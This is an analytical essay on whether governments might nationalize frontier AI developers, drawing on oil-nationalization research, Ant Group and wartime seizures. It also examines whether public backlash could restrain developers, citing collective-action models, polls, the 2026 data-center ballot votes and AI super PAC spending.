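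The analogy does not extend to who protects the owner. A foreign oil company could hope that its home government would send warships, but an American developer seized by its own government could rely only on American courts and voters.

### What the research on oil predicts

Economists have studied oil takeovers closely because there are enough cases for statistical analysis. The standard work is Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin's *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), which covers 1960 to 2006. An earlier version, which they summarized for VoxEU, covered 73 nationalizations between 1960 and 2002. They ask why a government would take over an oil company at all. Private companies tend to be more efficient, so the government could leave them in place and tax them heavily when the oil price is high.

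Their answer is that a government cannot bind itself to such a bargain, because it is both a party to the contract and the authority that enforces it. It keeps its word only while doing so pays. In simplified form, it nationalizes if

R − T > F₁ − F₂

where R is the whole of this year's oil revenue, T is the tax it would collect from the private company this year, F₁ is the value of future taxes from that company, and F₂ is the value of future income from a less efficient state company. Suppose that R is 10, T is 5 and the difference between F₁ and F₂ is 8. The government gains 5 now and loses 8 later, so it leaves the company alone. If the oil price doubles for a year, R becomes 20 and T becomes 10. The immediate gain is now 10, and the government nationalizes even though the country ends up with a worse oil industry.

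The data fit this prediction. Guriev and his coauthors compare each country with itself over time, which controls for permanent differences such as geology or culture. Governments were more likely to nationalize when the oil price was above its long-run trend and when political institutions put few checks on the leader.

Mahdavi reached similar results with a different measure, counting a nationalization when a state set up a majority state-owned oil company. He modeled the yearly probability of nationalization in 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005, using a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each country.

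| Change | Estimated probability of nationalizing in a given year |
|---|---|
| Oil price rises from average to three standard deviations above it | From about 1% to 4% |
| Country goes from full autocracy to full democracy | From 3% to less than 1% |
| Country joins the oil exporters' group OPEC | From 1% to just under 5% |

Countries were also more likely to nationalize in the year after others had done so, probably because each nationalization made retaliation against the next less likely. A steady yearly chance of 1 percent adds up to about 10 percent over a decade, and a yearly chance of 4 percent adds up to about 34 percent. Mahdavi counts 45 nationalizations since the 1930s, in a world with only about 60 significant producers.

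His model also makes mistakes. It gives Iran a low probability of nationalizing its oil in 1951, when oil was cheap, though Iran did so that year. It gives the United States a peak probability of 10 percent in 1974, though the United States never nationalized its oil. Studies also define expropriation differently. *Price or politics* (2006), a study of mining, counts any act that gives a country a larger share than the original contract allowed, including higher taxes. By that definition, Saudi Arabia's 1950 deal was arguably an expropriation too.

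None of this yields a probability for AI, because there is no record of past AI takeovers to fit a model to. Part of the reasoning still applies. A jump in a developer's value is like a jump in the oil price, and strong courts and legislatures make seizure less likely in both industries. But most of an oil field's value is already in the ground, whereas most of a developer's value lies in models it has not trained yet. The immediate prize R in the inequality is therefore small compared with the future income that a clumsy takeover would destroy. A war could reverse this, because a government that might lose next month cares much less about the next decade's models.

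### What happened to the oil companies' staff and investment

State oil companies often did badly after a takeover. In *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"*, Çakır Melek (2014) compared oil output per worker in four countries with the American figure, averaged over the five years before and after each takeover. Relative to the American figure, output per worker fell by about 30 percent in Algeria, 34 percent in Venezuela, 53 percent in Peru and 60 percent in Colombia. Part of this fall reflects job cuts by American companies in the 1980s, which raised American output per worker. OPEC's production limits cannot explain the whole fall either, since Peru and Colombia, where it was largest, were not members.

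Çakır Melek puts much of the blame on the loss of skilled foreigners. In Algeria they held 98 percent of the managerial and engineering jobs in 1962 and 28 percent in 1971. In Venezuela they started leaving long before the government took over the industry in 1975. *Oil nationalisations as protracted affairs* argues that the companies expected the takeover from 1958, when the government stopped leasing new fields, so they pumped what they had and explored less. According to a Venezuelan account published by AAPG, the petroleum geologists' association, politicians wanted complete self-sufficiency, but this was "impossible to attain", so the former owners stayed on in a supporting role.

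In Çakır Melek's simulation of the Venezuelan industry, a sudden takeover would have done more harm at first than an expected one, but less in the long run. If AI is similar, years of threats could damage a developer more than an unannounced seizure, because the researchers with the best offers elsewhere would leave early. Democracies cannot easily avoid this damage, because they must debate nationalization openly.

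Companies that stayed in risky countries also changed their behavior, by delaying production. *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2026) studied 7,450 oil and gas fields that started producing between 1960 and 1999. In the late 1960s the United States, Britain and France largely stopped using force to protect their companies abroad. Companies from those three countries then delayed production in places with weak institutions by two to four years, relative to similar fields and to companies from elsewhere. The delay kept more of the reward in the future, so the host government always had something to lose by breaking the contract. The delay cost each host country about $1 billion a year in revenue, but governments' share of the profits rose by 20 percentage points, which left them better off overall.

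A frontier developer already has some of this protection because it can always point to the next model. Deliberate delay would be much harder, because a rival would release something better in the meantime.

### Ant Group

A state can break an owner's control of a company without buying or confiscating it, as China did with Ant Group. Ant ran Alipay, one of China's two dominant payment apps, and arranged huge numbers of small loans. In November 2020 it was about to raise more than $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest share sale in history. On October 24 its founder, Jack Ma, accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop" mentality and regulators of stifling innovation in a speech. Officials summoned him on November 2, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to begin.

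In April 2021 the authorities ordered Ant to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. A firm owned by the city of Hangzhou later took a 10 percent stake in its consumer-lending arm. In January 2023 Ma gave up control, and his voting power fell from more than half to about 6 percent. That July regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries nearly $1 billion, and a share buyback valued Ant at about $79 billion, a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020. Nobody compensated the shareholders. Ant kept operating, and President Xi Jinping met Ma and other founders in February 2025, apparently to make peace, but Ma did not regain control.

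Regulators had serious reasons to act besides the speech. Ant kept only about 2 percent of the loans it arranged on its own books, so other lenders carried nearly all the risk of default, and regulators were already preparing new lending rules. The speech probably had more to do with the timing and the humiliation than with the rules.

Public criticism of officials counted against Anthropic too, but Anthropic could fight back in court, and Ma had no comparable remedy. Chinese officials wanted to make Ant safer and more obedient and did not need its technology themselves, whereas the Pentagon wanted to use Claude and so stood to lose from weakening Anthropic.

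### Strategic industries that stayed private

A list of seizures cannot show how likely seizure is, because it omits the companies that stayed private. Suppose that 100 companies have technology that a state cares about, and that states seize 10 of them, 9 of which are vital to the military. If 45 of the 90 companies that stay private are also vital, a vital company's chance of seizure is 9 in 54, or about 17 percent. A historian who studied only the seizures could wrongly conclude that vital companies usually get seized. Anyone who argues from the Manhattan Project and the railroads alone makes the same mistake. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to get more involved as AI grows in strategic importance, but they say that how companies normally develop national-security technology still needs research.

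During the Second World War, the US government paid for most of the new aircraft factories and leased them to private companies, which designed and built the planes. Boeing and Lockheed stayed private through that war and the Cold War. France, however, nationalized much of its military aircraft industry starting in 1936. Britain did the same in 1977, then began selling the nationalized company four years later.

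The chip industry had even closer ties to the military at the start, since the Pentagon and NASA bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms made in the early 1960s. The US government shaped the industry as a customer, and later through subsidies and export controls. It did not take a stake in Intel until 2025, when it did so with the company's consent.

Rocket launch is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that governments won't tolerate private companies having a veto over them. In June 2025 Donald Trump quarreled with Elon Musk and threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, then the only American craft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, urged the president to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act. Musk withdrew the threat within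 hours and the government went on buying from him, though the outcome might have been different if he had carried it out.

Someone who expects seizure can reply that the atomic bomb gave one side a decisive advantage and the state monopolized it, whereas planes, chips and rockets never gave such an advantage. This is the best argument for taking the Manhattan Project seriously as a precedent despite its poor fit. But it relies on a single technology, which the state did not have to take from a private owner.

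### Which features matter for AI

| Case | Could the asset move? | Was its value mainly in staff? | War? | Did the owner defy the state? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Designs could, plants could not | At first | Yes | No | State monopoly, partly opened from 1954 |
| Railroads | Hardly | No | Yes | No | Returned after 26 months |
| Telephones and telegraphs | No | No | Yes | Only Postal Telegraph | Returned after a year |
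| East India Company | No | Partly | Rebellion | It protested | Never returned |
| Iranian oil | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly reversed after three years |
| Ant Group | Hardly, since it needed Chinese licenses | Partly | No | Its founder criticized regulators | Still private, without the founder's control |
| SpaceX | Engineers could, launch sites could not | Largely | No | Briefly | Left alone |
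| Frontier developer | Weights and staff can, most compute cannot | Largely | Limited conflict in 2026 | Anthropic did | Open |

The American takeovers of working businesses, including the steel seizure that the Supreme Court overturned in 1952, all happened during wars and were temporary. The government acted to clear a bottleneck or prevent a strike, and the owners' defiance was at most a minor reason. If that pattern holds, a peacetime dispute like Anthropic's is unlikely to lead to a takeover, but a major war in which the army was short of compute might.

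States have mostly taken assets that are hard to move. Hajzler's *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments* found that foreign companies in developing countries were more vulnerable in mining and other resource industries than in other industries between 1993 and 2006. A data center is as hard to move as an oil field, but a company that saw a seizure coming could send a copy of its model weights abroad in hours. Export controls would make that a crime for an American developer.

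These cases are least encouraging about a government's chances of keeping the staff. No state in them took over an enterprise whose value lay mainly in a few hundred mobile experts, over those experts' objections, and kept it ahead of its competitors. The Manhattan Project's scientists were mostly willing recruits in a war they wanted to win. Iran got the wells and the refinery, but the people who knew how to run them went home. A copied model would still work after its makers had left, so a government that needed one model for one war would risk much less than a government that hoped to lead the field for years.

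## The argument that the public will reject AI developers

A state that takes over a developer has to keep its researchers working, whereas a public that opposes a developer only has to withhold something it needs. That makes rejection look easier than seizure. But the public has nobody who can sign an order on its behalf, so rejection happens only if many people reach similar conclusions and act on them. The prediction depends on five premises:

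1. Many people come to see AI as a harm or a threat.
2. They blame the developers.
3. Enough of them act, or a determined minority can block the developers by itself.
4. Developers depend on something the public can withhold, such as land, power, labor, custom or legal permission.
5. The state neither suppresses the opposition nor buys it off.

These premises can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that the public will impose costly limits, such as delays to data centers, court damages and bans on particular uses. The strong conclusion is that the public will overthrow the developers, either by taking the technology away from them through a ban or a forced break-up, or by bringing down a government that protects them. The strong conclusion requires a much stronger version of every premise.

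| Premise | Enough for costly limits | Needed for overthrow |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A local nuisance, or one profession's losses | A threat that most of the country feels |
| Blame | Developers are one target among several | Developers are the main target |
| Action | A few dozen objectors, or one plaintiff | A lasting national majority, or mass unrest |
| Dependence | Delay costs the developer money | The developer has no substitute, at home or abroad |
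| The state | It lets courts and planning boards do their work | It changes sides or loses control |

### Nate Silver's case for a backlash

In *The singularity won't be gentle* (2026), the election forecaster Nate Silver argued that AI would provoke a political backlash. His title is a reply to Sam Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. Altman accepted that whole classes of jobs would go away but expected people to adapt, partly because the world would be getting so much richer. Silver doubts the change will go so smoothly, and gives three reasons why people underestimate AI's political effects. Silicon Valley is insular and very rich, so he expects it to overreach. Many people on the left have dismissed AI, so he expects them to react more strongly once they see what it can do. And AI threatens the creative classes, who have disproportionate political influence.

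The point about the creative classes is probably the most useful, because it explains how job losses too small to notice in national statistics could still change politics. A few thousand unemployed lawyers and journalists can make more trouble for a developer than the same number of call-center workers, because they know how to sue and publish. The point about the left is probably weaker now, since Senator Sanders's bill to take half of the big AI companies suggests that part of the left already takes the technology seriously.

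Silver's reasons all concern how angry and well organized the opposition will be. They support the first three premises but don't show whether an angry public could stop a developer.

In November, Silver (2026) also wrote that it seemed "insane" for OpenAI, Anthropic and others to race toward superintelligence without a confident plan to control it. This complaint may appeal to different people than the one about jobs.

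### Whether people will see a harm and blame the developers

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 62 percent of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28 percent expected it to affect their own job. Carvalho attributes the gap to wishful thinking. If he is right, the public could quickly turn against AI once layoffs reach people who thought they were safe. But some respondents may be right to feel safe, since a plumber, for example, can reasonably expect AI to replace accountants first.

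People in any occupation can fear extinction. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that almost everyone there and at OpenAI saw a decent chance that their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. The technology critic Brian Merchant does not believe that AI will exterminate humanity, but in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) he writes that the idea may help fuel the movement against big technology companies. The lawyer Matthew Butterick is less hopeful. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he calls such scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" and says they do not point to realistic changes in policy.

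Both could be right, because people can join a movement out of fear without agreeing on what to demand. Opponents of a data center can work together even if one worries about unemployment, another about noise and a third about extinction. They would find it harder to agree on a national law. Someone worried about unemployment might accept very capable AI in return for generous payments, while someone worried about extinction would not.

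The public is more likely to fear AI than to blame its developers. A customer-service worker who loses a job will hear the news from an employer, and may blame the employer, the government or foreign competition before a software company in San Francisco. But the developers have made themselves easier to blame by predicting the job losses, as David Sacks complained. Warnings like Coxon's also make them easier to blame, because a company can't easily dismiss its own researchers as ignorant outsiders.

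### Whether enough of them will act

One objection is that people keep using products they say they dislike. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release, and someone who distrusts OpenAI but pays it every month seems to pose little threat to the company.

This objection only partly succeeds. A person who gives up a chatbot alone loses a useful tool and makes no noticeable difference to the company, so it makes sense to keep using it while hoping for regulation. Voting for a candidate who promises limits requires almost no sacrifice by comparison. Similarly, many drivers support stricter pollution rules for cars. Many people also use AI because their employer tells them to, which isn't evidence that they approve of it.

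Continued use does count against the strong conclusion. Customers may lose little if a developer is restricted, but a ban would take away a tool they rely on at work. As more people come to depend on AI, more of them would be worse off if the companies that supply it were overthrown, whatever they think of those companies.

Opponents may not need large numbers to impose costly limits on AI developers. A few dozen residents can fill a planning hearing, and a lawsuit needs only one plaintiff with a good claim. Butterick counts 142 American lawsuits over the use of copyrighted works to train AI. He is hardly neutral, since he helped bring the first of these cases and represents plaintiffs in eight, but his count shows how much litigation a small group can start without persuading a majority.

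### Why the timing is hard to forecast

Mass action is harder to predict than lawsuits, because each person's decision depends on what others do. The classic explanation comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Someone who is very angry, or has little to lose, has a low threshold. A county commissioner who would vote against a data center only after two neighboring counties had done so has a threshold of two.

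Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

Suppose that the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. The two crowds are almost identical, and the difference could hardly be detected in an opinion poll, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

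The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of people taking part at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r, because by then everyone whose threshold has been reached has joined.

The result can also be very sensitive to the spread of thresholds when they follow a bell curve. Suppose the average threshold is 25 percent. If the standard deviation, which measures how much thresholds vary, is 12 percentage points, about 4 percent of the crowd riots under the rule. If it is 12.3 points, nearly everyone does. The second crowd has the same average threshold but slightly more people at the extremes, and the few extra people with low thresholds are enough to bring in the rest.

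This sensitivity depends partly on an unrealistic assumption, that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced it with a probability of taking part:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already taking part, and m sets how strictly people follow their thresholds. With m at 0.2, people depart from their thresholds about 3 percent of the time on average. In Granovetter's second crowd, when only the first person is rioting, each of the two people with a threshold of 2 has about a 45 percent chance of joining in the next round. There is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of them joins, so the gap is unlikely to stop the riot for long.

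Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness of this kind removed most of the unpredictability, and that it mattered more in larger groups. So in a whole country, one missing person will not decide the outcome, and the general level of anger predicts it better than Granovetter's example suggests. They also found that randomness can start a cascade in a group with no instigator, so the lack of a well-known leader is weak evidence that opposition to AI will stay small.

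Forecasters also have to guess at opinions that people hide. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that people who dislike their government conceal it while the opposition looks weak. In his model, each person weighs the rewards of being on the popular side against the discomfort of pretending. Let x, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly someone privately favors the opposition, and let S be the share of public support that they expect the opposition to have. In simplified form, they speak out if

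A(S) + H(x) > B(1 − S) + H(1 − x)

where A and B are the social rewards for siding with the opposition and the government, and H is the value of being honest. If each term simply equals the number in its brackets, the condition becomes S + x > 1. Someone with an x of 0.9 then speaks out once they expect the opposition to have more than 10 percent of public support. Each person who does so raises S for everyone else.

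Kuran cites as evidence several revolutions that surprised even the people with the most at stake. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and 16 months later he fled the country. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, privately expected the Shah to stay in power.

Kuran's model fits AI poorly in one respect, because Iranians risked prison for saying what they thought, whereas Americans can safely criticize OpenAI to a pollster. Kuran describes a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, and democracies hold secret ballots regularly. His model fits better where speaking out is risky, for example among politicians who need donations from the technology industry or employees who could lose valuable jobs. After Coxon resigned, other safety researchers, including some still employed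 at Anthropic and OpenAI, also spoke publicly. That looks like a small version of Kuran's process, though a few researchers talking about risk is far from a staff revolt.

This doesn't show that a cascade is likely. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), a simulation of Kuran's theory, treats revolutionary cascades as possible but rare. Kuran also warns that a revolution exposes conflicts that nobody had noticed, which makes it seem inevitable afterwards. If the public does turn on AI developers, people will find plenty of early signs of it in 2026, but they could have found many of the same signs if nothing had happened.

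### What the public can withhold

Land and electric power are probably the public's best means of pressure at present, because developers need much more of both than they have. Much of the compute Anthropic was counting on in mid-2026, for example, was under leases that had not begun, and some of the sites presumably still needed permits or power connections. A developer that already had all the data centers it wanted could ignore local opposition to new ones.

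A government can weaken this pressure by overriding local rules. Carvalho expects officials to exempt AI from restrictions on land use and energy, partly because they fear falling behind China. They also need economic growth to pay for pensions and health care. The US Treasury estimated unfunded federal obligations at $79.5 trillion over 75 years, nearly all for Social Security and Medicare. Carvalho thinks no government in that position will deliberately slow a technology that might rescue its finances. If local opposition did stop construction, companies could build in countries where residents have less say.

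Labor gives the public less leverage over AI developers. Most workers can strike against an employer's use of AI, but they have no labor to withhold from the developer itself. The exceptions are researchers whose departure could ruin a developer seized by a state, and the construction and power workers who build and supply data centers. A boycott by individual users would hurt a developer less if most of its revenue came from businesses.

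Withholding legal permission may be the public's most powerful way to reject AI developers, since a court or legislature can stop a whole line of business. But the public has to work through institutions that may side with the developers. Butterick reports that in September 2026 the US government filed a statement in one of the copyright cases supporting the view that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use.

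### Whether the state will suppress the opposition or buy it off

Governments facing unrest have often made concessions. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote to prevent revolution. Payments to the poor would have been cheaper, but elites could have stopped them once the danger passed. The vote was a more believable promise because it gave poorer people some power over future taxes and spending.

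An uprising in one country can frighten governments in others. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that the revolutions of 1848 in France and Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. A violent rejection of AI in one country might likewise lead neighbouring countries to regulate it strictly, even if they had no violence themselves.

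Small concessions can backfire. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest in *Democratization or Repression* that opponents may take them as a sign of weakness and demand more, which leaves the elite to choose between repression and large concessions. For example, if an AI company offered a town a new school in return for a data center, other towns might demand more.

Modern democracies have already extended the vote, so a government that wants to calm people about AI would have to offer something else, such as income payments or a public share in the companies. These offers could make the strong conclusion false even if the first four premises are true, because people who receive a large monthly check from the AI industry have a reason to keep it in business. The weak conclusion depends much less on whether the state can buy people off, since generous payments are themselves a costly limit if the developers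 have to fund them.

### Whether the chance to resist is closing

The main counter-argument is that AI will remove the public's power to resist. Carvalho argues that elites shared wealth and political power because they needed workers and because unrest disrupted production. If AI and robots can do the work, owners lose little when people strike and gain little from keeping them healthy or educated. Carvalho therefore doubts that elites would agree to a universal basic income, and considers the result worse than feudalism, in which lords depended on their peasants.

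Carvalho also expects AI to make protest harder. He cites research on China, where local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems that then helped reduce it. He also thinks AI entertainment could distract people from politics. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. It assumes that AI and robots can replace nearly all human work. The scenario is still a useful challenge to Silver, because Carvalho accepts that AI will cause upheaval but denies that the public will win.

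*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about soldiers. It links the rise of modern democracy to guns, which made large armies of ordinary people more useful than a few armored knights. Robot soldiers might reverse this, because they could obey orders that human troops would refuse. The history is debatable. One reader objects that guns and pikes were beating cavalry by about 1500, long before most of Europe became democratic.

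Another reader replies that no number of robots can secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the government is willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. A modern economy also produces little for rulers if nobody will cooperate with them. The essay's defenders answer that cooperation matters less once robots do the work. Which side is right therefore depends on how much of the economy still needs people and how ruthless the government is.

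A toy model shows why timing matters. Let a be the share of work that AI can do. Suppose that public anger is proportional to a, and the power of a strike is proportional to the share that AI can't do, 1 − a. The pressure that strikers can apply is then a × (1 − a), which is greatest when AI can do half of all work. If votes and permits give the public additional power that AI does not reduce, equal to that of a general strike before any automation, the pressure becomes a × (2 − a), which rises until AI can do all work.

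| Share of work AI can do | Pressure from strikes alone | Pressure with votes and permits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.99 |

If people can only withhold their labor, they will have the least power when they are angriest, after AI has replaced them at work. They could still act then if elections and local vetoes keep working, as they do in 2026. Developers still need sites and power connections, officials need votes, and armies need soldiers who will follow orders.

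Carvalho would answer that these protections can decay as the need for workers declines. As income-tax revenue falls, he expects governments to depend on taxes from the AI sector, which would give the sector influence over how much they can spend. He expects democracy to reach a "point of no return", though he doesn't say when, and wants citizens to act before then, for example by choosing some legislators by lot. But he also suggests that rival factions within the elite might help protect the public. Companies that compete as fiercely as OpenAI and Anthropic may not find it easy to rule together.

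If people believe they will soon lose the power to reject AI developers, they might reject them sooner, before the worst harms arrive. That belief also makes them harder to buy off, because a promise of income for life is worth little from someone who will soon have no need to keep it. For the same reason, a temporary payment would not have satisfied the crowds of the nineteenth century. People who took Carvalho's warning seriously would want something harder to cancel, such as voting shares, while a strike or an election could still force the developers to agree.

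## How far public opposition to AI has gone

By the end of 2026 most Americans opposed having a data center near them, and voters in dozens of towns had acted on that opposition. But no public had shut down or broken up a frontier developer, and people were using the developers' products more than ever. Polls are the weakest evidence of rejection because people give up nothing by answering them; votes, lawsuits and strikes are stronger evidence.

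### What people tell pollsters about AI

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and has hardly moved since. It was 50 percent in 2025. Garekar (2026) reports in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* that it was 52 percent in June 2026, but the two-point rise could easily be sampling error. Most of the change in the national mood, which Garekar calls striking, had happened by 2023.

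Young adults are an exception because their concern is still rising, and much of it is about jobs (Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). They are also the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally (McClain 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). Yet they use AI more than older adults do. In Pew's 2025 figures, 58 percent of adults under 30 had tried ChatGPT, against 34 percent of all adults. This should worry developers who hope that familiarity will make people like AI.

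People can also be concerned about AI and still want some of it. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in late June. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI doing tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. But people were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical work if a human reviewed it. Someone with those views wants rules for AI but might well vote against a ban.

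Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34 percent and only 16 percent in South Korea. Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries found a mix of concern and excitement, though more people expected AI to cause job losses than growth (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). A developer that loses public support in the United States may therefore still be accepted in countries such as South Korea.

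### The turn against data centers

Opinion about data centers changed much faster than opinion about AI. Fortune (2026) reports that trackers from Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all showed an even three-way split becoming majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, polls by Gallup and by The Economist and YouGov found that at least 71 percent of people opposed a data center in their area, a larger share than opposed a nuclear plant.

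The wording of these questions varies, but the answers are similar. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64 percent said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. Nearly three-quarters of Pennsylvania voters told Quinnipiac in July that they did not want a data center in their backyard. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (cited in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

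Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst also asked people for their reasons in an August survey of 1,000 US adults, and describe the results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Sixty-five percent opposed building data centers in their communities, including 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans. In their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned environmental harm, such as draining the local water supply, and 15 percent mentioned their quality of life, such as noise, neither of which is a complaint about what AI models do.

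Other people do connect data centers with AI. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard focus groups describe data centers as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Some participants wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on them. Telling people that data centers also run Netflix and GPS did little to win them over, because those services already worked and people saw no need for more buildings.

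### The local votes of November 3

On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side that wanted to limit development won 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for certain developments. The count comes from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American elections.

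| Measure | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| **Voters approved** | **27** | |
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 |
| Partial ban, for example on large sites only | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Voter approval for big projects | 2 | Ohio 1, Wisconsin 1 |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
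| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| **Voters defeated** | **13** | |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 |
| Rezoning land for industry | 4 | Ohio |
| Adding data centers to a site's permitted uses | 1 | Nevada |
| Terms for a village's talks with a data center company | 1 | Ohio |

Nine of the 40 victories were on non-binding questions, so 31 had some practical effect. Several of the partial bans would block the kind of site that frontier developers want. For example, four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and a large site for training models can need hundreds of megawatts.

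These votes are better evidence than any poll, because they had consequences and the results were so lopsided. Opponents also won all six of the year's earlier local votes. In February it was still news that two Wisconsin cities would vote on the subject at all (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters in two Wisconsin cities to decide on ballot measures*). But the 41 contests are not a random sample of the country. A question usually gets on a local ballot because a project has already made people angry, and towns that welcomed a data center for its tax revenue had little reason to hold a vote. Just over half of the contests were also in Ohio.

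The opponents' motives were mostly practical. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) emphasizes anger over utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizers had been fighting such projects for years.

### How the industry's candidates did

The congressional results are harder to interpret. AI industry money went to two rival networks of super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which gets significant support from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according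 to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

In South Carolina's Senate race, two pro-industry super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 to 46.7 percent. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him.

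The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain much of an ally.

The network became cautious after that. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how AI super PACs changed tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and held $34 million in cash (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). That month, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

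Some counts of the AI industry's election losses also include the crypto industry's. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But about $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto, including the $64 million spent against Brown in Ohio. A later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), shows why the winning record that crypto groups advertise means little. Their main fund backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was already the favorite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

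### Whether voters were rejecting AI or Trump

The AI industry can read the election as a vote against President Trump more than against technology. Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in races where AI played no part. They gained a net 262 state legislative seats and took control of most chambers for the first time since before the 2010 elections. Other rich backers lost too. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) lists defeats for Elon Musk's pick in Texas and for two billionaires who ran for office themselves.

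Several individual races fit this reading. In a Florida House district, Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. He won, although Public First, which favors safeguards, spent more than three times as much on the Republican. Two Republicans who took a hard line on data centers also lost. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data center development as his race tightened. In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity promised a statewide moratorium and called her opponent, Governor Josh Shapiro, the "biggest data centre cheerleader in the nation".

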